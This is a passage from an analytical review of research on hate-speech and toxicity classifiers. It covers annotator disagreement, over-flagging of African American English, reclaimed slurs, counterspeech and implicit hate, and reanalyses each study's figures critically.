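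The second dataset contains about 5,700 tweets, each judged by five crowdworkers as sexist or not. The majority labelled 31.5% of the tweets sexist, and using the minority labels instead raises the share to 34.3%. The annotators disagreed on about a third of the tweets, and because there are only two possible labels, using the minority label reverses the verdict on all of these. Together, these figures imply that roughly 18% of tweets would change from not sexist to sexist and 16% from sexist to not sexist. The outvoted annotators were therefore less sensitive to sexism than the majority almost as often as they were more sensitive.

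The small difference between the two sets of labels grew in the models' predictions. RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that Pandya and colleagues adapted to the task, classified 28% of tweets as sexist after training on majority labels and 49% after training on minority labels. The minority labels were also harder to learn. Tested on the same kind of label it was trained on, the model had an F1 score of 0.84 with majority labels and 0.68 with minority labels. A site that replaced majority labels with minority ones would catch more sexism but also flag many tweets that most annotators considered harmless.

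Pandya and colleagues point out that their study is about minority views rather than minority groups. They had no information about the annotators' identities, so they could not tell whether women were outvoted more often than men.

### Disputed posts in HateXplain

Muhumuza and colleagues studied how a model treats posts on which its annotators disagreed, using HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) built the dataset by having three crowdworkers label each post as hateful, offensive or normal. They first gave 621 workers a trial and kept the 253 who labelled most accurately by the researchers' standards, which may have removed some unusual judgements before any vote. They also excluded from their analysis 919 posts on which all three workers chose different labels.

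Of the 15,383 posts used for training, 48.7% had at least one dissenting annotator. The test set had 950 disputed posts, and on 405 of them (42.6%) the annotators were split only between the labels "hateful" and "offensive". Muhumuza and colleagues argue that annotators draw the line between offence and hatred in different places, and that a majority vote hides this.

That is plausible, but the 42.6% figure does not show that disagreement is unusually common at the boundary between offensive and hateful. Annotators can split over three pairs of labels, so an even spread would put a third of disputes there. The paper's statistical test compares how often annotators disagreed about posts with each majority label, and the rate was 67.9% for offensive posts, 50.5% for hateful ones and 35.5% for normal ones. A high rate is to be expected for "offensive" because it is the middle category, with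 a neighbour on either side. In the other 57.4% of disputes, at least one annotator thought the post was normal, and the outcome of those disputes determines whether a harmless remark gets flagged.

The researchers then trained three versions of BERT, a 2018 language model from Google. One learned from majority labels and another from soft labels. The third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged those outputs to reach a decision.

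| | Majority labels | Soft labels | One output per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on agreed posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts with an "offensive" majority | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong on hateful/offensive disputes | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

The soft-label model did no better on disputed posts than the majority-label model, as the threshold argument predicts. Both models had learned from the same votes and had to give one answer. Separate outputs did not help either. Averaging them also pools the annotators, so a minority's judgement can disappear at that stage even if the model has learned it.

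Muhumuza and colleagues treat the fall in accuracy from about 80% to 58% as a failure caused by majority voting. However, they scored all three models against the majority label, the same standard that the paper criticises. Human annotators would also have done badly on this test. Every disputed post was a two-to-one split, so its three annotators matched the majority two thirds of the time, compared with 100% on agreed posts. That is a drop of 33 points, larger than the first two models' drop of about 22. Low accuracy on disputed posts shows that their labels are hard to predict, but not that the models misjudged anyone's speech.

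The confidence figures are better evidence of harm. When annotators disagreed over whether a post was hateful or offensive, and the majority-label model's answer differed from the majority vote, its confidence averaged 71%. A moderator who saw that score would have little reason to suspect that the annotators had disagreed. Soft labels reduced the average to 65%, a small but real improvement. Separate outputs reduced it to 50%, but averaging 106 differing opinions almost always lowers confidence, and this model was also the least accurate on disputed posts.

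Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. It reports a test set of 1,892 posts, but its counts for the three labels add up to 1,924. The larger number is probably right, since it is a tenth of the dataset without the three-way splits and fits the reported overall accuracy of 69.1%. The paper also reports that about 70% of predictions on disputed posts matched the majority, which contradicts the 58% accuracy it gives for the majority-label model on those posts. Another 29% of that model's predictions matched the dissenting annotator, and the remaining 13% matched no annotator.

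When only three annotators label each post, a two-to-one majority can be wrong. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a review of 597 HateXplain posts where another model's prediction differed from the official label. The two reviewers found problems with 335 of those labels. HateXplain records which communities each post targets, including Muslims, Jews and women, but not who the annotators were, so nobody can tell whether the person outvoted on a post about Muslims was Muslim.

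## Do classifiers flag minority dialects more often?

Many datasets do not record who the outvoted annotators were, but researchers can still test whether classifiers trained on those datasets treat dialects differently. Two 2019 studies ran this test and found that the classifiers flagged tweets in AAE more often than tweets in white-aligned English, typically about twice as often. Both studies relied on the dialect classifier that Dodge and colleagues later ran on C4, so "AAE tweets" mostly means tweets that this classifier labeled as AAE.

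### Harmless tweets marked offensive

Sap and colleagues used two Twitter datasets labelled by crowdworkers. The Davidson dataset (2017) contains 24,783 tweets collected using hate-speech search terms and labelled "hate speech", "offensive" or "neither". The Founta dataset (2018) contains about 100,000 tweets labelled "hateful", "abusive", "spam" or "none".

In the Davidson dataset, the probability that a tweet was in AAE had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive", where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It had almost no correlation (−0.06) with the more severe label "hate speech". In the Founta dataset, the correlation between AAE and the label "abusive" was 0.35.

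The researchers then trained a neural network on each dataset and compared its errors on tweets from the same dataset.

| Error | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson: other tweets classified as "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Founta: other tweets classified as "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Davidson: offensive or hateful tweets classified as "neither" | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Founta: abusive, hateful or spam tweets classified as "none" | 4.2% | 30.5% |

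The classifiers were therefore stricter with AAE, and they missed a larger share of the white-aligned English tweets that annotators had flagged.

The 46.3% figure covers every tweet without the label "offensive", including some that annotators had called hate speech, so it is not quite a false positive rate for harmless speech. It also rests on few tweets. The classifier was right about 94.3% of the AAE tweets, so it misjudged 5.7%, and the tweets not labelled "offensive" can have been at most 12% of the total (0.057 ÷ 0.463). Annotators had therefore called at least seven in eight of the AAE tweets offensive, which reflects the search terms more than how people usually write AAE.

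Sap and colleagues also tested the classifiers on a more natural sample of 56 million tweets from 2.8 million users. On average, the Davidson classifier gave AAE tweets a 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. The Founta classifier's average probabilities for "abusive" were 24.6% and 11.4%, respectively. Nobody had labelled these tweets for toxicity, so the researchers had to assume that the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects.

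The last test used 5.4 million tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey, so it didn't have to guess their dialect. They included 3,184 White and 374 African American participants. The Davidson classifier's average for "offensive" was 20.0% for African American users and 13.5% for White users. The Founta classifier's average for "abusive" was 10.8% for African American users and 7.4% for White users. These gaps are smaller, as expected, since many Black Americans tweet partly or entirely in standard English. The tweets of African American users still scored about one and a half times as high.

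### Telling annotators about the dialect

The gap could arise because annotators mistake harmless AAE for abuse. To test this, Sap and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to judge 1,351 tweets from the two datasets. One group saw only the tweets. Another also saw each tweet's likely dialect, and a third was told to consider the writer's likely race. Five workers in each group judged each tweet. They answered "no", "maybe" or "yes" when asked whether it offended them and whether it could offend anyone.

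With "no" counted as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1, the average answer on whether an AAE tweet could offend anyone was 0.55 without a hint and 0.44 with either hint. The share of "yes" answers fell from 42.5% to 33.1% with the dialect hint and to 30.1% with the race hint. The score for whether the tweet offended the workers themselves fell from 0.33 to 0.25 with the race hint, but the dialect hint made no statistically significant difference to it.

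Some labels on AAE tweets therefore depend on what annotators know about the writer. The experiment can't show which labels were better, because it had no separate panel of AAE speakers and three quarters of the annotators were White. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that the hints may have helped annotators understand the tweets or made them reluctant to seem prejudiced.

The wording of the question mattered more than the hints. Without a hint, 26.9% of answers said that an AAE tweet offended the worker personally, while 42.5% said it could offend someone. Dataset creators who ask whether a text could offend anyone will get many more "offensive" labels, whatever their annotators know about AAE.

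### Five datasets, two keywords

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) tested more datasets with a simpler classifier, which weighs individual words and short phrases. They used the Davidson dataset (which two of them had helped to create), the Founta dataset, one by Waseem and Hovy (2016), a partly relabelled and extended version of that one by Waseem (2016), and one by Golbeck and others (2017).

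They trained a classifier on each dataset and ran it on tweets from the same collection of tens of millions that Sap and colleagues used. They compared 1.1 million "black-aligned" tweets, by users whose tweets the dialect classifier mostly labeled as AAE, with 14.5 million "white-aligned" tweets.

| Training data | Who labelled it | Label | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
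| Waseem and Hovy | Researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem | Activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson | Crowdworkers | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson | Crowdworkers | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck | Researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta | Crowdworkers | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta | Crowdworkers | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

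"Racism" was the only label given more often to white-aligned tweets. The classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy dataset gave it to 0.3% of them and 0.1% of black-aligned tweets. Both rates are low, probably because most of the racist examples in that dataset attack Muslims rather than Black people.

A classifier trained on Waseem's dataset labelled black-aligned tweets as sexist twice as often as white-aligned tweets, even though feminist and anti-racist activists had annotated the data. The activists may not have known African American English (AAE), even if they knew a lot about sexism.

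Black-aligned tweets might contain more of the words that annotators object to, so Davidson and colleagues ran a second experiment on tweets that shared a keyword, either "bitch" or the form of the n-word ending in "-a", which many Black Americans use among themselves. Most of the gaps shrank but remained. Among tweets with the n-word form, the Waseem and Hovy classifier labeled 14.7% of black-aligned and 10.0% of white-aligned tweets as sexist, while the Golbeck classifier labeled 8.5% and 7.8%, respectively, as harassment.

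In a few cases, the gap reversed. For example, the Davidson classifier labeled 64.5% of white-aligned tweets with the n-word form as hate speech, compared with 57.8% of black-aligned ones. It labeled nearly all the others "offensive," so it flagged more than 99% of both groups' tweets. The Founta classifier similarly flagged practically all tweets containing "bitch" as hateful or abusive, although it labeled black-aligned ones hate speech 2.7 times as often as white-aligned ones, the largest ratio in the study. A site that removed everything either classifier flagged would have treated the two groups' tweets with these words alike.

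It would still have removed more black-aligned tweets, because the n-word form appeared in 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned tweets, and "bitch" appeared in 1.7% of black-aligned tweets and 0.5% of white-aligned tweets. But these two words cannot explain most of the gap. The Davidson classifier flagged 22% of all black-aligned tweets as hateful or offensive, and at most 4 of those 22 percentage points came from tweets with either word. Without those tweets, it would still have flagged about 18%, compared with about 8% of white-aligned tweets. Other swear words and harmless features of AAE may each account for some of the rest.

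The two 2019 studies agree closely, but they share the two largest training datasets and the same collection of tweets, so they are not independent. Only the test on users of known race adds evidence from a different source.

### Swearing or grammar?

Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, tried to find out which features of AAE lead classifiers to flag it. They trained one BERT model on the Davidson dataset and another on the surviving part of the Founta dataset, then ran both on 50,000 tweets that were at least 90% likely to be AAE. The Davidson model classified 28.5% of the tweets as offensive, and the Founta model classified 19.9% as abusive.

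To test the effect of word choice, the researchers replaced the swear words in about 6,000 tweets with milder ones, such as "butt" for "ass". The share that the Davidson model classified as offensive fell from 96.2% to 64.1%. With the Founta model, the share classified as abusive fell from 67.8% to 51.0%, and the share classified as hateful fell from 27.9% to 5.5%. The Davidson model classified one tweet containing "ain't none wrong with yo ass" as hate speech, but as normal once "butt" replaced "ass". The Founta model classified both versions as abusive.

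The researchers read 50 of the new tweets and found that the replacement had worked in 78% of them, removing all the swear words and keeping the meaning. Even if the Davidson model flagged every failed rewrite, it must also have flagged more than half of the successful ones. Some of those tweets may be real insults, which are still insulting without the swearing.

Bose, Pandey and Fund repeated the swear-word experiment in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* and broadly confirmed the result, but the size of the effect depended on how they replaced the words.

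Grammar seemed to matter much less. Harris and colleagues listed phrases typical of four grammatical features of AAE, including habitual "be" ("he be working out") and double negatives. The Davidson model labeled 25.4% to 28.7% of the tweets with each feature as offensive, about the same as the 28.5% for all the tweets.

This is weak evidence that using AAE grammar does not harm the writer. The researchers compared tweets that contained a listed phrase with tweets that did not, but all 50,000 were probably in AAE, and those without a listed phrase could have had other AAE grammar. The list also included "gonna" and "wanna", which people also use in casual English outside AAE. Harris and colleagues recommend comparing each construction with its standard English equivalent.

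The swear-word result is more convincing, but it also lacks a comparison with white-aligned tweets, whose scores would presumably fall too without the swearing. It shows that the classifiers react to swear words, and the word counts by Davidson and colleagues help explain why that affects AAE more.

Grammar can matter a great deal in other tasks. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) found that three grammatical features explained most of the drop in language models' accuracy on questions in several dialects. One was leaving out the verb "to be", as in "they walking too fast".

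### Do large language models do the same?

Each classifier in these studies learned what is offensive from one set of tweets. A large language model can judge a text without such training, so the error rates from 2019 and 2022 do not apply to it.

An early test had mixed results. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024) used a small language model, Llama 3 8B, to rewrite each of 3,000 sentences from online forums, a fifth of them hateful, in five varieties of English. They asked four models whether the originals and the rewrites were hateful. The best of the four, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, changed its verdict on 8.5% of sentences rewritten in African American English, 7.7% in Jamaican English and between 10% and 11% in British, Indian and Singaporean English.

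By that count AAE did better than British English, but the direction of the label changes matters more. Harmless sentences were more likely to be relabeled "hateful" in the African American or Jamaican version than in the others. Hateful sentences were more likely to lose that label in the British, Indian or Singaporean version.

Rewriting errors probably caused some of these changes. The AAE version of a harmless remark about a medical procedure added a complaint about having no time for "no mess", and Llama 3 8B, which was also one of the judges, then labelled the remark hateful. In the British version of a threat to shoot children, the shooting became a "bashing", and the same model no longer labelled it hateful. In 372 cases the rewriter produced only a refusal, which a judge would be right to label harmless. If most of these were refusals to rewrite hateful sentences, they could make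 up as much as an eighth of the hateful rewrites.

Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2025) ran a broader audit in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*. They took 380 English statements that people had already rated for toxicity and produced versions, mostly with software, in 60 language varieties, including ten English dialects besides standard English. Five models then rated each version from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely toxic).

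The table shows how often a model's rating changed. "Toxic" statements are those that model rated 4 or 5 in standard English, and "harmless" ones are those it rated 1 or 2.

| Model | Toxic, rated lower in English dialects | Harmless, rated higher in English dialects | Harmless, rated higher in standard Finnish | Harmless, rated higher in Finnish dialects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.0% | 2.8% | 4.0% | 10.1% |
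| Mistral NeMo | 43.5% | 11.5% | 7.1% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.8% | 9.5% | 11.3% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.1% | 26.8% | 19.7% | 51.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35.2% | 24.3% | 19.9% | 48.6% |

In English, all five models lowered their ratings of toxic statements more often than they raised those of harmless ones. For GPT-4.1, the strongest of the five, the main risk was therefore missing abuse in dialect rather than flagging harmless dialect. Two of the smaller models raised their ratings of about a quarter of the harmless statements.

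These figures probably exaggerate the effect of dialect. A rating of 5 can only change by going down, and a rating of 1 can only change by going up, so any inconsistency in a model's ratings would look like an effect of dialect. The study does not show how often a model gives an unchanged statement a different rating. A drop from 5 to 4 also counts as a lower rating, although many sites would remove the statement either way.

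For AAE, the study measured how closely the models' ratings matched human ones, with 100 meaning perfect agreement. GPT-4.1 scored 65.2 on the AAE versions and 66.1 on standard English, and Mistral NeMo scored 69.8 and 70.0. Neither gap is large enough to worry about. However, the software that produced the AAE mainly changes grammar, and work by Harris and colleagues suggests that vocabulary matters more, so a model could do well on this test and still misjudge a sentence like "I saw his ass yesterday".

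### Dialects of other languages

The study includes both standard Finnish and 23 Finnish dialects, which helps separate the effect of dialect from that of translation. Llama, Qwen and Gemma raised their ratings of harmless statements at least about two and a half times as often in the dialects as in standard Finnish. In Arabic, all five models did so more often in regional varieties than in the standard language. Qwen's rate was 9.8% in standard Arabic and 26.2% in the regional varieties.

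The pattern does not hold in every language. Norwegian has two written standards, and the models treated them almost identically. In Chinese, four of the five models raised their ratings less often for the other varieties than for the one used as the standard.

Nearly all of this text came from translation or dialect software, which may produce sentences that no speaker would write. The exception is a casual Bengali version, which a speaker from Dhaka restated aloud and a program transcribed. Gemma raised its ratings of 26.9% of the harmless statements in this version and 7.0% in standard Bengali, while GPT-4.1 did so for 5.3% and 4.0%. Transcription errors may have contributed to Gemma's higher rate on the casual version.

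The newest model in these toxicity audits is GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. There appears to be no comparable audit of the leading models released in 2026, so it is unknown whether they flag harmless AAE more often than standard English. It is also unknown for many guard models. Malik and colleagues tried to include one, Llama Guard, but it returned refusals instead of verdicts they could analyse. *DIA-HARM* (Lucas, White and colleagues, 2026) covers 50 English dialects but tests disinformation detection. Some of its detectors failed on dialect and others performed well.

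### Prejudice about the writer

More recent studies test whether language models associate dialects with stereotypes. A model can associate a dialect with negative stereotypes without flagging text in that dialect as offensive, so these studies cannot fill the gap in the toxicity audits.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) summarises the best-known finding, from Hofmann and colleagues (2024). Models described African Americans fairly positively when a text mentioned race, but judged writers negatively when only dialect suggested their race. The contrast was especially strong in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. That training may have taught the models to avoid openly racist statements without changing the associations behind them.

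AAE and standard English are difficult to compare partly because they differ in prestige as well as in the race they suggest. Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji addressed this by adding Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. According to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), they wrote 260 sets of sentences with the same meaning in all four varieties and had ten open-weight models judge the writers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates. The models associated different dialects with different stereotypes.

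*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports that models showed more bias when the input identified someone as a speaker of a German dialect than when it contained text written in one. Hofmann and colleagues found the opposite for race, perhaps because developers have trained models to be careful about race but not about German dialects.

Haq and Saldías found that dialect can also make a model more permissive. Two open-weight models refused fewer requests and gave less sanitised answers when the request opened in AAE or Singaporean English than when the user stated their identity in standard English. However, the study represented each dialect with a single invented opening. The one for AAE began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", so the AAE result may reflect how models respond to an imitation of the dialect more than how they respond to its speakers.

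## How are reclaimed slurs, counterspeech and implicit hate misread?

Unlike dialect, a writer's relationship to a slur may leave no trace in the text. One Twitter user with non-binary pronouns in their profile wrote "I wish I had another queer coworker". With a harsher slur in place of "queer", the same sentence could be a joke among friends or a stranger's insult. A moderation service normally receives only the text, with no information about the writer, so it has to give both the same score.

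In 2021, Thiago Dias Oliva and two colleagues found that Perspective, the toxicity scorer the New York Times used for its comments, rated tweets by drag queens from the television contest RuPaul's Drag Race as more toxic than tweets by white nationalists (recounted in Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024, *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*). Perspective measures rudeness rather than ideology, so it can penalize the mock insults that many queer communities use to build solidarity and miss a white nationalist's polite argument for racial separation.

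### The same words from different people

Dorn and colleagues built a dataset to isolate the effect of the speaker. They took 109 tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles and replaced the slur in each with eight slurs in turn. Six gender-queer annotators, two per text, judged whether each text would be harmful if its author belonged to the group the slur names, and if the author did not. They judged 15.5% of the texts harmful from an insider and 82.4% harmful from an outsider.

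Some of that gap comes from the instructions. The definition of harm given to annotators listed nine offences that counted only when an outsider committed them, including using a slur pejoratively, and two that counted for everyone. Anyone who followed it would have judged insiders more leniently, whatever their own views.

Even so, the figures help to show the difficulty for a system that sees only text. Suppose that insiders write a share *q* of the posts with a certain wording. If the two rates above apply, the chance that such a post is harmful is

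0.155*q* + 0.824(1 − *q*)

which is below one half when *q* is above 0.48. A system that flags everything above 0.5 will therefore let all these posts through if insiders write most of them, and flag them all if outsiders do. If outsiders write 70% of them, it flags every insider's post too, although about 85% of those are harmless. The group that uses a phrase most often determines how the system treats everyone who uses it.

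Some texts reveal that an insider wrote them, for instance by saying "us". Both annotators thought the wording of 464 texts showed this, yet the best F1 score that any of five models achieved on these texts was 0.24. This score makes the models look worse than they were, because when so few texts are harmful, even a modest number of false alarms lowers F1 sharply. The reported shares of harmful texts that each model caught are all multiples of one fifteenth, which implies that only 15 of the 464 were harmful.

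The published figures imply that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged about 60% of the harmless texts in this group, Meta's Llama 2 about 45% and Perspective nearly 20%. Ordinary tweets would probably produce lower false positive rates, because Dorn and colleagues chose tweets that another classifier, Detoxify, scored as highly toxic.

Telling Llama 2 that an insider had written the text made almost no difference on these 464 texts. Adding four worked examples with explanations cut its false positive rate to about 15%, by the same calculation, but it then caught 11 of the 15 harmful texts instead of 13. The examples also made the language models' scores depend less on which slur was used. Without extra context, the choice of slur explained at least 19% of the variation in each model's scores, compared with at most 5% in the annotators' judgements.

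### Quoting a slur or a stereotype

Counterspeech is easier to recognise because the evidence is usually in the text. Philosophers distinguish *using* a word, as in "Bananas have a peel", from *mentioning* it, as in "'Bananas' has seven letters". Someone who writes that the claim "Jews are born greedy" comes from medieval stereotypes is mentioning the claim to reject it, and a reader can see that without knowing who wrote the sentence.

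*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can distinguish using hateful language from mentioning it. Each pair of texts contained a hateful statement and a human expert's reply. GPT-4 misclassified 20% of the replies as using the hateful language. When asked instead whether each text was hate speech, it wrongly flagged 8.9% of the replies and missed 20% of the hateful statements. Perspective's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20% of the replies and missed 37% of the hateful statements.

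GPT-4 tended to wrongly flag the same replies in which it mistook a mention for a use. Across replies to hate speech and to misinformation, it flagged 15.8% of those it had misread this way, compared with 4.5% of the others. Gligorić and colleagues conclude that confusing mention with use causes the false positives. It may well cause some of them, but a reply that is hard to understand could also lead to both errors without one causing the other.

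How often GPT-4 flagged counterspeech also depended on the target of the hate. It flagged 12.2% of replies defending Jewish people and 1.2% of those defending women. Identity words had a similar effect on Jigsaw's early classifier.

Gligorić and colleagues reduced these errors by explaining the distinction to GPT-4, giving it examples and telling it to reason step by step. The share of replies it wrongly flagged fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of hateful statements it caught fell only from 80% to 77.6%. The counts are small, however, and the reported reduction of 82.61% is a fall from 23 replies to four. Experts also wrote the replies, presumably more calmly than most people who answer abuse online. Gligorić and colleagues warn that a more lenient system could let through hate disguised as counterspeech.

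People who describe abuse they have suffered face a similar problem, because they often have to repeat the abusive words. On one neighbourhood-based social media platform, five widely used moderation algorithms, including recent language models, disproportionately flagged posts in which users described being targets of racism. Human users disproportionately flagged these posts too.

### Do members of the group agree?

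Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked members of the groups that slurs target to identify reclaimed uses in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (short for "if you know, you know"). They collected 300 texts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the b-word ("bitch") and the f-word, which targets gay men. Six Black annotators judged the n-word texts, six LGBTQIA+ annotators the f-word texts and nine women the b-word texts.

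The annotators answered seven questions about each text, including whether the slur would be reclaimed, as an expression of pride or a sign of camaraderie, if the author belonged to the group. They also judged whether the use was derogatory, whom it targeted, and whether a moderation system should report the text as hate speech if its author was an insider or an outsider.

Chance and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is

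α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is how much annotators disagreed about the same text, and *D*ₑ is how much they would have disagreed if their answers had been shuffled among the texts. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Researchers usually consider 0.8 high.

| Question | F-word | B-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Is it reclaimed, in either sense? | 0.10 | 0.21 | −0.03 |
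| Report it if the author is an insider? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Report it if the author is an outsider? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Overall figure given in the paper | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.06 |

The overall figures appear to be averages over the seven questions, including an optional one on which agreement was close to zero. The second row matters more for moderation. Annotators called 73% of the n-word uses reclaimed, so two answers from different texts would match about 61% of the time. Two answers about the same text matched about 60% of the time, so knowing one Black annotator's answer did not help predict another's.

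Agreement may have been so low partly because the annotators had no training for the task and some texts made little sense without context. Two women read a joke about wanting "a lemonade moment" differently because only one of them took it as a reference to Beyoncé. A few texts also contained no slur, such as one about an actual dog and several that used the f-word as British slang for cigarettes.

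The boundaries of the group were also unclear. In an interview, one trans annotator said the f-word was for cisgender gay men to reclaim, and was therefore out-group language. Another interviewee heard more malice in the form of the n-word that ends in "-er".

The annotators came from professional networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers, so they were unusually familiar with content moderation. Chance and colleagues did not intend them to represent their communities. The texts were not a representative sample either. Nearly half (141) came from DynaHate, a dataset of texts that people wrote to fool a hate-speech classifier.

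Even among these annotators, the author's identity made a clear difference on average. They wanted 24% of n-word texts reported if the author was Black and 54% if the author was not. For the f-word the figures were 29% and 56%, and for the b-word 41% and 56%. Dorn and colleagues found a much larger gap, from 15.5% to 82.4%, perhaps because the annotators here had no definition that treated insiders and outsiders differently.

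Perspective can't make that adjustment. It gave every n-word text an identity-attack score of at least 0.40. On average, its scores differed from the share of annotators who wanted the text reported by 0.42 when they imagined a Black author and by 0.14 when they imagined an author who wasn't Black. For the f-word, the imagined author made almost no difference to this gap, and for the b-word, the gap was slightly smaller when the author was an insider.

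### Do newer systems recognise reclaimed slurs?

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) used the same 300 texts to test four moderation systems that could succeed Perspective: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard. They also tested four general-purpose models from related families (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildChat) and kept Perspective for comparison.

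The reference label for each text was its annotators' majority vote, which was "reclaimed" for about 59% of the texts and "derogatory" for the rest. Across all three slurs, Cohen's kappa between the systems and these labels ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement. Agreement was highest for the b-word. For the n-word, every system scored near or below zero, with Llama 3.1 the highest at 0.04.

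Always answering "reclaimed" would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation were more accurate than that, and only after Chance and Chang had given them extra definitions. Systems built for moderation did not do consistently better or worse than general-purpose models. ShieldGemma had a higher F1 score than Gemma 2, but GPT-4o did slightly better than Omni-Moderation.

WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs and nearly every derogatory use, so its verdicts barely distinguished the two. Its developers designed it mainly to check requests to chatbots rather than tweets, but a website that used it to moderate posts like these would still remove all the reclaimed ones.

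In Chance and Chang's study, annotators agreed most about whether uses of the b-word were reclaimed, less about the f-word, and no more than chance about the n-word. The systems' kappa scores followed the same order. Chance and Chang see the poor results for the n-word as a sign that these systems serve Black users worst, which may be true, but the kappa scores can't show it. When annotators agree no more than chance, a majority vote of six depends largely on which six people took part, and a seventh Black annotator might also have scored close to zero against it.

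The systems and the annotators also had different tasks. The annotators assumed the author was an insider when they judged whether a slur was reclaimed. The basic prompt for the general-purpose models did not mention the author, and the guard models only checked whether a text broke their own policies. Chance and Chang counted a flag as a verdict of "derogatory". If a system doesn't know who wrote an n-word text, flagging it is not obviously a mistake, since the annotators wanted 54% of such texts reported when the author was an outsider.

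Chance and Chang describe Omni-Moderation both as a service that returns probabilities and as a model that writes explanations, so it is unclear how they obtained its labels. The results also do not cover the leading models of 2026, because all eight systems first appeared in 2024 or earlier.

### Telling a model that reclaimed use is allowed

ShieldGemma takes a policy and a text as input and estimates the probability that the text violates the policy. Its standard hate-speech policy prohibits racial slurs. Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation, and ShieldGemma's F1 score for identifying reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64.

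This looks like a success until one compares it with a system that calls every text reclaimed. Such a system would find all the reclaimed texts and be right 59% of the time, for an F1 score of

2 × 0.59 × 1 / (0.59 + 1) = 0.74

Making ShieldGemma more lenient about everything would therefore tend to raise its score, whether or not it recognised reclaimed language any better.

That mostly seems to have happened. The estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed texts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. The larger fall for reclaimed texts suggests that the new sentence had some of its intended effect, but the pattern did not hold for every slur. For the n-word, the falls were almost the same, at 0.15 for reclaimed texts and 0.13 for derogatory ones. For the b-word, the fall was larger for derogatory texts (0.05) than for reclaimed ones (0.02). A site that adopted the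 amended policy would remove fewer reclaimed slurs but also miss more real attacks.

Chance and Chang gave the general-purpose models and Omni-Moderation a longer prompt that defined "reclaimed" and "derogatory". F1 scores rose for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 but fell for Llama 3.1 and WildChat. The prompt also told the models to assume, as the annotators had, that the author was an insider, so the improvements may have come from that assumption instead of the definitions.

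The definitions changed how the models explained themselves. Words such as "pride" and "camaraderie" became common. "Reclamatory", which appeared only in the longer prompt, became the most characteristic term in explanations of why an n-word text was *derogatory*. The models repeated the definitions whichever verdict they gave. Before the definitions were added, their explanations had referred more to details of the text, such as emoji and hashtags.

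Errors on reclaimed slurs may therefore be harder to fix with instructions than errors on quoted ones. GPT-4 could apply the distinction between use and mention because the replies contained the evidence, but a definition of reclamation doesn't identify the writer. Guessing the writer's identity from other data might help, but Chance and colleagues oppose it because it would support surveillance.

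### Hate without slurs

A system that relies on slurs and group names will also miss hate that contains neither. One text in ToxiGen, a largely machine-written dataset of implicit hate, claims that a person's worth correlates with the melanin in their skin. It is plainly racist, but it contains no swearing and does not name a race.

Hartmann and colleagues audited five commercial services between March and August 2024 and measured both kinds of error. Besides ToxiGen, they used SBIC, a collection of real posts with many implied stereotypes, and two datasets of more explicit abuse, Civil Comments and HateXplain.

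| Service | Hate missed, ToxiGen | Hate missed, SBIC | Hate missed, Civil Comments | Harmless text flagged, ToxiGen | Harmless text flagged, HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 51.9% | 25.1% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 44.2% |
| Google | 35.5% | 22.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 76.8% |
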